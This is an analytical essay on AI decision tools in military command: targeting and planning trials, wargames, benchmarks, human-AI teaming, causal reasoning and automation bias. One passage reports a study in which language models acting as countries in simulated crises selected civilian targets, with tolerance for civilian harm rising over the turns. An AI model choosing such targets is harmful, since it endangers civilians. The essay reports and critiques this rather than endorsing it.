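The best-known figure comes from Probasco's study of XVIII Airborne Corps. She writes that the corps, using Maven and a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, matched the cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American campaign that began in 2003. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

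The corps did this in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The task ran from finding possible targets to assigning them to guns and launchers. Probasco reports that the two cells performed equally, but she cites no source and does not name the measure, such as targets per hour or minutes from detection to firing. Her team interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched one exercise. It also worked under a formal agreement with the corps, which shared data from the system, so the claim depends largely on the unit that built the tool.

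The headcount is uncertain too. At least 21 companies helped to develop Maven, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, but it is unclear whether the twenty include any of these engineers. The comparison is also uneven, because the 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps could schedule its targets. But even if the corps had needed 200 people, ten times the number claimed, its staff would have been nine-tenths smaller than the 2003 cell's.

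Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write that Maven reduced the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. Probasco reports no such time saving. The factor may instead come from a comparison of staff numbers, since 2,000 divided by 20 is 100.

Much of the saving probably came from the easy access to satellite images that Maven gave the officers who coordinate artillery, and from the manual work it spared them. That is a good reason to use Maven, but a weaker reason to believe its labels. The corps's own operators did not always believe them, and Probasco found that they switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling.

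### Plans in seconds

The US Air Force has run the most publicised tests of machine-written plans. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, brings software developers and military operators together in Las Vegas for about two weeks. The developers write a tool for one part of directing an air battle, and the operators try it in a simulation.

The task in the second sprint, in July 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for each target. In the service's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the tools took under ten seconds, generated thirty times as many options as unaided crews, and were about as accurate as people.

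Other officials gave different figures for speed. The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, put the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A general on the project said that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, which works out at roughly 400 times faster per plan. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the general added that some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

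The large number of options is less useful than it sounds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. About 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, though Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 options would be faulty. No crew could check all 300, so it would depend on how well the tool ranked them.

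The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the numbers that supporters quote most. American, Canadian and British operators worked with tools from six companies and one Air Force team. The task was now to write whole courses of action, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the machines were "up to 90%" faster than people, who typically took about 19 minutes. He also reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote.

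Henley does not define "valid" or say how many people took part, how many plans the evaluators scored, or whether the evaluators knew which plans a machine had written. She compares the best of several tools with people in general and does not report the other tools' results. If the tools differed partly by luck, the best tool's score overstates how good it is. Plans were scored only as valid or not, so a plan that would work but waste half the force's missiles could count the same as an excellent one. The simulation could not fully include weather, which had caused the tools problems in July, so staff added its effects by hand.

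Ohlund was careful about the result. He explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put the operators under pressure and outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the AI tools all received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot or misremembered when time ran short. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned and reformatted all of that material beforehand, and in a war somebody would have to repeat that work each time the data changed. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

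Later experiments have been more realistic but offer few numbers. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools, so that one identified objects, the next matched weapons to them and the third wrote the plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, an air battle manager said his team finished five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. A more recent sprint changed the rules of engagement mid-simulation, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or validity.

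### A land battle in a video game

The Army's own planning experiment concerns ground combat, though in a simple form. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the Army Research Laboratory gave a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, excerpts from doctrine, a description of a river with four bridges, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position. The model had to plan how a task force would cross the river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. The researchers then ran its plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II.

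A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or retreating over a bridge. The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. They also gave the system two fixed pieces of human advice, which were to first send both friendly aircraft against the enemy's aircraft and then split most of the ground force against the enemy's two artillery units.

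Even without advice, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems that had trained on thousands of simulated battles. The best version, with advice, came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score, even though the expert could redirect units throughout the battle with a mouse and keyboard and the model issued only one set of orders at the start. But the model's plans lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier systems did, and Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the single set of orders may be the reason.

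The score partly hides those losses. Destroying an enemy unit adds as many points as losing a friendly one subtracts, so trading them one for one leaves the score unchanged. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language models in military decisions, warns that optimising for enemy casualties or ground gained can reproduce old fallacies about attrition. The enemy in the game was also easy to predict. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings, its aircraft flew a set patrol, and the model knew where everything was. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can turn complete information into workable orders within seconds, but a real staff spends much of its effort trying to get that information.

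In July 2026, soldiers tried a newer version of COA-GPT at the Army's largest experiment, in California. Several headquarters can direct this version by drawing on a shared map. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the aim of cutting planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no results.

### When a bad plan arrives first

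Wargames at the US Army War College show that a plan produced quickly can still delay a staff. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game in July 2025 in which a team had Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant, which ran on the language model GPT-4o. Once the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players saw the flaw about thirty minutes into play, and one of them still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

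In a second exercise that month, Army strategists in training wrote proposals for responding to a Chinese cyber-attack. They never considered Taiwan, and Donovan's output did not mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about a situation with no precedent. The exercise is weak support for so broad a conclusion, because the students missed Taiwan too, and it took an experienced facilitator to notice. The students did improve on Donovan's first recommendation by settling on a much less aggressive policy.

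Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They do not report how an unaided team did in the same game, and GPT-4o was more than a year behind the best models by late 2026. But the first game does show a delay that the DASH figures leave out, because the timing stops when the plan appears and so excludes the half-hour a team then spends on a bad one.

### Newer models and staff work

The test closest to the work of an ordinary Army headquarters took place at the Command and General Staff College, where majors learn staff work. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), by an instructor and a student there, compares 14 students who analysed a mission by the usual method with two who built AI agents to do it. The 14 took about five hours (about 70 person-hours), and the two took two hours (four person-hours), including an hour to set up the agents.

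The machine-made briefing scored 60 per cent for equivalence to the students' briefing, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. An exact match counted as 100 per cent, so the scores measure similarity rather than accuracy. The agents would have lost marks for improving on the students' work, and the article describes the agents' mission statement as clearer than the students'. More seriously, the machine-made briefing lacked risk assessments because nobody had told the agents to produce them.

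Staff officers of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe using an AI tool during a training rotation in Louisiana. It turned a transcript of their discussion into a first draft of the brigade's order in thirty minutes, and the staff completed three full orders in about 23 hours each. Relying on a machine to write up the staff's own thinking is much easier to defend than asking it what to do.

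Commercial AI models now compare well with senior officers on strategic knowledge. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that four of them took the college's oral examination early that year, with unscripted follow-up questions. All four passed, and the best, Anthropic's Claude, averaged an A. Six of the eight examiners rated the models average or better compared with graduating students. However, the examiners knew that they were questioning machines. One model also cited an obsolete procurement process and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Boyce and colleagues state that passing the examination does not replicate the judgement and reasoning that officers need.

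*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), the most recent and most demanding test of planning, gave twenty current models ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents of the kind a staff would receive, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Each model had to write a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words for each crisis. Military planners wrote 1,257 requirements across the ten crises, and another model marked the analyses against them. Its marks agreed with those of four qualified planners about as well as the planners agreed with one another, which was only moderately. Most of the team work for Scale AI, which makes Donovan.

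The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58 per cent for points stated outright in a single document, 49 per cent for points that required combining facts, and 33 per cent for judgements the model had to infer. Models did worst, at 31 per cent, on identifying the information the commander would need for later decisions. Letting them reason for longer made little consistent difference.

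About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but the model wrote only "willing regional partners". An officer would see nothing false in that phrase but could not plan from it. The models also made three to five listed mistakes per briefing, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A staff that wants to rely on such a draft must therefore also read the source documents, which uses up some of the time saved.

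### The human alternative

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had planners mark the models' briefings but not write their own, because a team needs a week or more to write one. With no human score for comparison, the models' 62 per cent is hard to interpret. It would be alarming if a competent staff scored 90 per cent, but a strong argument for using the machine if a tired staff scored 45.

Supporters of reliance are right to insist on this comparison, because critics tend to compare the machine with an ideal officer who is rested, experienced and has read everything. Army staffs were planning poorly in large exercises before they had language models, and the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct identification under stress. The harsh conditions of the third DASH sprint are partly a strength for this comparison, since people in war also face unfamiliar problems with too little time, and about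 half of the human plans failed under those conditions. The unfamiliar stand-in data is harder to justify, because the operators normally work with real figures for weapons they know.

Adding a person to a good machine does not necessarily improve its results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant.

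Combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. In one of the pooled experiments, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. A plausible explanation is that people who know a subject well can also tell when the machine is wrong.

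Combining people and machines also reduced performance mainly in tasks that required a decision. Combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text, although few of the experiments tested such tasks. This fits the experience of the brigade in Louisiana, where the software drafted text and the officers decided what it should contain.

Rules already require a person to approve the output, so an army usually has to choose between a staff with the tool and a staff without it. The findings support giving staff the tool, because on average people did better with the AI than alone. But if testing has shown that a tool beats its users at a particular task, an officer who overrules it on a hunch will probably make the results worse. This is the strongest evidence for giving recommendations more weight, though it applies only to tasks where that testing has been done.

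The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and did not involve staffs under attack. Models have improved greatly since, so there should now be more tasks that AI does better alone and that human corrections make worse. Military trials have not yet tested this properly. The second DASH sprint compared people with and without the tools, the third compared people's plans with the machines', and the staff college compared an aided team with an unaided one. A trial would have to score officers alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same problems to show whether officers improve a machine's plans or make them worse.

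### An enemy who decides faster

The last argument is about speed, and it holds even if the machine is no better than a good staff. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, extends the old naval principle of striking effectively first to every kind of combat. If the enemy can find and shell a headquarters within minutes, a staff that needs an hour to approve a good plan may be killed before it can carry the plan out.

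Suppose an enemy battery will move in 15 minutes. A plan that takes 19 minutes to write will be too late, however good it is. If a program writes one in a minute, the staff could spend ten minutes checking it and still fire in time. The machine then allows more careful judgement, provided the commander uses the saved time for checking and not for taking on more targets.

Often, though, the main delay comes from something other than the staff's planning. If a brigade needs two hours to plan and six to move into position, cutting the planning time by 90 per cent reduces the total from eight hours to six hours and twelve minutes. This saves less than a quarter of the total time, though that may still be worthwhile.

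Gallitelli also gives the main objection to his own argument, which depends on the word "effectively". He recalls that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, managed by numbers, with enemy dead as the measure of progress. Units inflated their counts, and the totals were a poor guide to the other side's will to fight. In a later survey, only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count a valid measure. Processing those figures faster would have led the Pentagon to the same wrong conclusion sooner.

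CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Probasco's study, warns in a separate report that commanders who overestimate their tools may make hasty or under-resourced decisions. It adds that no system can remove the uncertainty from questions such as what the enemy will do. Wilcox and Metcalf object by asking how commanders can direct a battle that moves faster than they can understand it. If a side is known to react at once, an enemy can also exploit this by showing it something to react to.

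Despite these replies, slowness is still dangerous, because an officer who waits for certainty about the enemy's intentions will wait too long, with or without software. Speed is most valuable when the opportunity is short, the facts are easy to check and a mistake would do little harm, as when a battery fires back at guns that radar has just located in open country. It matters much less when a division is deciding which river crossing to attack, because the division can usually spare an hour and cannot undo the attack. No published trial has tested the argument directly, which would mean having a fast, machine-aided staff and a slower one each fight the same free-thinking opponent and comparing how often each wins.

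## What do human adaptability and causal reasoning add?

Officers who would rely more on soldiers' judgement expect people to notice and explain an enemy's changes of method better than software does. They draw on writers including a Prussian general, a fighter pilot, several economists and a computer scientist. Some of these writers' arguments still apply to the AI models of 2026, but others apply only to older software.

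### The trained eye

In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz estimated that uncertainty hides three-quarters of the things on which a commander has to act. He therefore thought a commander needed two qualities. One is *coup d'œil*, French for a glance, which he defined as "the rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind would miss or reach only after long study. The other is resolution, the courage to act on that insight despite doubt and responsibility.

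A less famous passage, relevant to a headquarters with live data feeds, describes how a commander can learn more yet become less certain, because reports arrive one at a time and keep contradicting expectations. Faster reporting doesn't solve this and may make it worse.

Clausewitz judges commanders by their average results, because anyone may be right once by accident. But few generals fight enough battles to have a meaningful average, and historians remember the ones whose intuition worked. *Coup d'œil*, a commander's intuitive grasp of a situation, also sounds rather like a computer-vision model's ability to recognise a pattern quickly, after many examples, without being able to explain how. If people have an advantage, it must lie in situations unlike the examples they learned from. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*,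 add that officers develop this skill by practising judgement and could lose it by deferring to software.

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a theorist, wrote directly about unfamiliar situations. His best-known idea is the OODA loop, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. Boyd put most weight on orientation, meaning the habits, culture, experience and new information through which people interpret what they observe. In popular versions of the idea, whoever completes the loop faster wins.

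In his 1976 essay *Destruction and Creation*, Boyd argued that any set of ideas about the world eventually stops matching it, and that refining those ideas from within only widens the gap. He concluded that people have to break the ideas into parts and build something new. In later briefings he illustrated this with an imagined snowmobile, made from the skis on a ski slope, the outboard motor of a boat, the handlebars of a bicycle and the rubber tracks of a toy tank.

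Suppose an enemy who fears drones stops using lorries and sends shells forward on motorcycles. A detector trained to find lorries will indicate that supply traffic has stopped. An analyst who knows that the guns are still firing has reason to doubt this, and may work out what the motorcycles are for. Boyd's example illustrates this kind of thinking but does not show how often tired officers manage it. Language models also recombine ideas readily, but it is harder to pick the combination that fits the facts.

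### Why Johnson thinks commanders matter more

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, draws on Clausewitz and Boyd to argue that AI makes human commanders more important. Machine learning finds patterns in past cases, but wars supply few comparable cases and much false information. People can reason from a surprising fact to its best explanation (abduction) and reflect on their own thinking. Small tactical decisions can also have large political effects, so an army cannot contain the risk by limiting AI to minor tasks.

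Junior leaders would then have to judge whether a prediction is reliable, whether it is right to act on it and whether the tool needs adjusting. Johnson doubts that training can prepare them for all this, and adds that interference from generals would deprive young officers of practice. He therefore makes a stronger case that human judgement is needed than that people can provide it.

The argument also rests on a description of algorithms as "static, pre-defined, and isolated". That description fits a detector that nobody updates better than it fits Maven, whose developers use analysts' verdicts to improve its models, or a language model that can search the latest reports and propose several explanations for them. Scarce data and enemy deception remain problems for both systems.

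### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide the labour more precisely by splitting a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it includes both labelling a vehicle and forecasting a river crossing. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

Suppose software forecasts an 80 per cent chance that the enemy will cross at the northern ford. Moving the reserve north would save ten vehicles if the forecast is right and lose thirty if it is wrong. Over ten such nights, the move would on average save 80 vehicles and lose 60, so it is worth making. But if a field hospital lies behind the southern ford, the commander may consider a wrong move as bad as losing fifty vehicles. With the same forecast, the expected loss over ten nights is then the equivalent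 of 100 vehicles against a gain of 80, so the reserve should stay put.

In economics, when a good gets cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, so cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this idea to prediction and argue that judgement should become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. They expect the balance between people and machines to depend on the data and on how hard the judgement is.

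| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement easy to define | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| Judgement difficult | People and machines together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

Judgement can also come before the prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that if someone can specify in advance what to do in each case, a machine can apply that judgement many times. The Army's attack guidance matrix already works this way. Making these judgements in advance concentrates authority at the top, while cases too varied to specify spread it among junior leaders.

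The actions a language model proposes reflect values, whether or not anyone chose those values. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acting as the countries involved. All three models selected civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 0.90. The models' score for tolerating civilian harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

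These off-the-shelf models are now old, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions would behave. The differences between the models tested matter more than the rates, because an army that swaps one model for another may change how much civilian harm its draft plans allow, even if no commander has reconsidered how much is acceptable.

The enemy also responds to good prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to "change the problem" by using new tactics, pursuing unexpected aims or corrupting the data. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay argues that military AI is likely to work best in orderly institutions with settled procedures. A corps headquarters that receives the same satellite feeds every day is closer to those conditions than a patrol in an unfamiliar town.

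### Puzzles and mysteries

Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, makes a similar distinction between puzzles and mysteries in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. A puzzle has an answer, even if nobody has found it yet. During the Cold War, the number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle, and America spent billions on satellites to solve it. A mystery has no definite answer yet, because the outcome depends on future interactions among many factors. Analysts can only identify those factors and consider how they might combine.

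The number of launchers behind a ridge is a puzzle, and a detection model can help solve it. Whether the enemy will attack next week is a mystery, partly because the answer depends on what the defenders do. Treverton notes, for example, that the hijackers of September 2001 chose their plan because they had found gaps in aviation security. Collecting more intelligence often solves a puzzle, but it can make a mystery harder to understand by adding irrelevant reports. Software that sorts those reports is useful for both, provided somebody has asked the right question.

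The economists John Kay and Mervyn King take up the distinction in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. One of their tests for a puzzle, listed in Roblog's *Puzzles and mysteries* (2020), is whether people understand the underlying process more or less completely. Where they do not, Kay and King distrust precise probabilities. John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* describes the 2011 meeting where President Obama considered raiding the house where Osama bin Laden might be living. One CIA officer was 95 per cent sure that bin Laden was there, most advisers said about 80 per cent, and some said as low as 30. Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

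The example is odd because bin Laden either was in the house or was not, which makes his presence a puzzle. The numbers obscured the advisers' different interpretations of much the same evidence. *Radical Uncertainty*, King's summary of the book, recommends starting with the question "What is going on here?" and choosing arrangements that will still work in several possible futures. A brigade commander could follow this advice by keeping the reserve between the two fords.

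A future that no machine can predict may be just as unpredictable to a general, so the limits of certainty do not show the power of human judgement over artificial intelligence, although NYU Stern's *Radical Uncertainty* page presents them as evidence of it. Probabilities are useful when they come from many similar cases, and they let a staff check afterwards how good its forecasts were.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

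The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) states the argument about causes mathematically in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. He sorts questions into three levels and shows that information from a lower level alone cannot answer a question from a higher one.

Seeing means using one observation to infer another. Pearl writes it as P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x occurred. Doing means predicting what would happen if someone made x occur, written P(y | do(x)). The two probabilities can differ sharply, as the following invented record of 100 attacks shows.

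| | Successes with a bombardment | Successes without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong defence | 20 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| Weak defence | 9 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
| All attacks | 29 of 50 (58%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

Bombardment raised the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent against strong defences and from 80 to 90 per cent against weak ones. A tool that compared only the overall success rates would still advise against it, because commanders mostly used bombardment against strong defences, where attacks were more likely to fail.

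Pearl's remedy is to calculate the success rate separately for each kind of defence and weight the rates by how common each kind is. Half the defences were strong, so bombarding every time would give a success rate of (50 + 90) / 2, or 70 per cent, and never bombarding would give (30 + 80) / 2, or 55 per cent. These estimates are correct only if the strength of the defence alone influenced both the choice to bombard and the result. If the best brigades also got the most shells, the calculation would overstate the effect of bombardment, because some of the success would be due to the brigades.

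Imagining means working out what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. Suppose a brigade attacked a strong position without bombardment and failed, and an officer wants to know whether bombardment would have saved the attack. Out of 100 such attacks, 30 would succeed without bombardment and 50 with it. If bombardment never ruins an attack that would have succeeded without it, it would rescue 20 of the 70 failures, or 29 per cent. If it ruins all 30 of those attacks, it would rescue 50 of the 70, or 71 per cent. More records of the same kind would not narrow that range. The officer would need to know how bombardment affects an attack, for instance whether it warns the defenders or leaves craters that stop the attackers' vehicles.

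### When the enemy learns what the software watches

Pearl's levels explain why a forecast can fail even when the sensor works correctly. Suppose an enemy makes a crossing on 100 of 200 nights. It moves bridging equipment forward before 80 of those crossings, and also on 20 of the 100 nights without one. Staff who see the equipment move can expect a crossing 80 per cent of the time.

Now the enemy learns that the brigade reacts to bridging equipment, and sends decoys forward on 80 per cent of quiet nights. Equipment appears to move before 80 crossings and on 80 quiet nights, so movement implies a 50 per cent chance of a crossing, which is what the staff would have guessed without the satellite image. The image looks the same as before, so a model trained on the earlier nights will still output 80 per cent.

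Recording how often the forecasts come true would reveal the problem, but slowly. Five correct forecasts out of the next ten would suggest a problem, because sound 80 per cent forecasts have only about a 3 per cent chance of doing that badly. But few brigades will face ten possible crossings in a campaign. An officer who asks why the equipment is moving can suspect a decoy before the first failure.

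The officer can also look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as large stocks of ammunition and fuel. Suppose these appear before 60 per cent of crossings and on 10 per cent of quiet nights. Finding them then implies a crossing in 60 cases out of 70, or 86 per cent, even if the bridging equipment no longer helps predict one. But an officer who wrongly assumes the enemy is using decoys will treat a good 80 per cent forecast as a coin toss.

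Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. With the decoys, the image looks the same but the object in it is different. An object can also stay the same while its appearance changes. In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at an airbase with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft.

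Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of bare bombers but only 30 per cent of those with tyres placed on top. Once half the bombers have tyres on them, it finds only 60 per cent overall, although its test report still lists 90. A person still recognises a bomber with tyres on it. Developers can fix the model by adding pictures of such bombers to its training data, but no number of extra pictures of bridging equipment will show what the enemy intends.

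Repairs have to keep up with the enemy's adaptations. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, hit about 70 per cent of its targets when Ukraine first used it. About six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the figure was 6 per cent. Excalibur does not make recommendations, but a tool that does could become outdated just as quickly after testing.

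### Human explanations also fail

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. According to the Stanley Center, he reasoned that a real American attack would involve a massive salvo. He tested the machine's alert against his idea of what produces an attack.

Ten years earlier, Israeli military intelligence had reasoned in much the same way and been wrong. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Officers called this "the conception". Good evidence supported it, but President Sadat had since decided on a limited attack that did not need those weapons.

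Egypt held repeated exercises along the Suez Canal, and Israel carried out a costly partial mobilisation in the spring of 1973 for an attack that did not come. In October, Israeli observers saw troops and bridging equipment gathering at the canal. Intelligence chiefs interpreted this as another exercise until almost the last moment. Egyptian forces crossed on 6 October.

These analysts were reasoning about causes, and their theory helped them dismiss accurate observations. Software trained on the earlier exercises might have done no better, because it would have learned that movements at the canal rarely led to war. Israeli intelligence later created a small unit to argue against the prevailing view. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023.

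### Can a machine reason about causes?

Pearl wanted to give machines the ability to reason about causes, and he never argued that only people can do it. His paper describes a program that takes a question, some data and a diagram of the user's assumptions about what influences what. The program works out whether the assumptions and the kind of data available can answer the question. If they can, it produces a formula and an estimate, and if they can't, it reports failure. A planning tool that reported failure in such cases would be more useful than one that always gave a confident answer.

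Someone still has to draw the diagram. In the bombardment example, analysts cannot use the data to test the assumption that only the strength of the defence influenced both the decision and the result. An officer who knows how the brigades received their shells may be able to challenge it. Writing assumptions down also makes them easier to criticise. If Israeli analysts had drawn an arrow from "long-range aircraft" to "Egyptian attack", a sceptic could have disputed that specific link.

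Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about actions it had not met before. Language models now regularly answer such questions, though how well they do so is disputed. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes their difficulty to their training data, which record what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. This explanation is incomplete, because the data also include experiments, histories and people's arguments about causes. Pearl also accepted that a machine can learn the effects of actions by acting and observing the results. Systems that train on thousands of simulated battles do this, although the enemy behaviour they learn is simulated.

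*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. Another model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into causal steps and judged whether the text supported every link. It also marked the answer against a list of requirements written for that question. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6 per cent, and the lowest of the six scored 52 per cent.

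All six models scored 8 to 16 percentage points lower for supporting their causal links on history and society than on science and technology. War is more like history and society, because it involves people reacting to one another. The scores are limited evidence, though, because they measure whether an answer is coherent and complete, not whether its causal claims are true, and the judge came from the same company as the top-scoring model. Wang and colleagues also report no scores for people, so an officer might do better or worse than 64.6 per cent.

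In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, so sceptics can no longer safely assume that original ideas must come from people. But mathematical problems are puzzles in Treverton's sense. The rules stay fixed, a program can check the proof, and no opponent changes the problem in response to an attempt. Military planning is less orderly, and the models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested on it were weak at inference.

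### Which limits better software could remove

Some limits hold in principle, for people as much as for software. If the enemy commander has not yet chosen a ford, no photograph can show which one it will be. Records of past attacks cannot show what a new action would cause without assumptions about how the records arose. Someone with authority has to choose how much a hospital is worth compared with fifty vehicles, because this is not a fact that anyone could discover. A machine can then apply that choice.

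Shortages of data are easier to fix. Developers can photograph more bombers with tyres, and an army that records its forecasts and their results will gradually learn which forecasts to believe. In the meantime, people have an advantage if they know things that nobody has entered into the system, such as what a prisoner said that morning or how the opposing commander behaved last month, but the advantage shrinks once somebody enters those facts.

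Sensors limit human analysts and models equally. If both see the same photograph of an inflatable tank, they have the same chance to notice that it has left no tracks. A heat sensor or a patrol that walks up to the decoy could expose it. The patrol helps because it gathers new evidence, so its value doesn't depend on how good human intuition is.

In practice, the main limit on causal reasoning may be time. Asking why the bridging equipment moved, considering other explanations and sending someone to look for fuel stocks can take hours, and an analyst with 72 seconds for each detection can do none of this. Causal reasoning is therefore most useful the day before, when the staff decides which signs to trust, which of them the enemy could fake and what evidence would change its assessment.

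## Do soldiers trust machine advice too much or too little?

An officer who accepts every software recommendation will never ask why the bridging equipment moved. Critics of military AI often expect officers to behave this way. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports a Washington hearing in September 2026 at which critics warned that targeting software may work faster than humans can check it. The opposite failure, ignoring good advice, gets less attention, but armies also lose guns and soldiers that way.

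Four experiments have measured how people respond to machine advice on simple military decisions, one with the general public and three with cadets or military personnel. None of the three military experiments found participants doing whatever the machine recommended. But the tasks differed from headquarters work in ways that probably made the advice easier to resist.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

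*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest of the four studies, with about 1,000 adults surveyed in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers.

Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each one, and some features were partly or wholly hidden. They then received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could change their answer.

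The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right. In about one round in nine, people received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers mainly measured how often people switched their answer after receiving advice, which they did 23 per cent of the time.

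Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining a short quiz, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and experience of using it or of programming. They expected a hump. People who knew nothing would distrust the machine, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall somewhere in between. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own grasp of a subject. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice did rise and then fall:

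| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

People whose scores for overall AI background were near the average were the most willing to switch. An army that gives its officers a one-hour introduction to AI might therefore make them trust it more without making them better at judging it.

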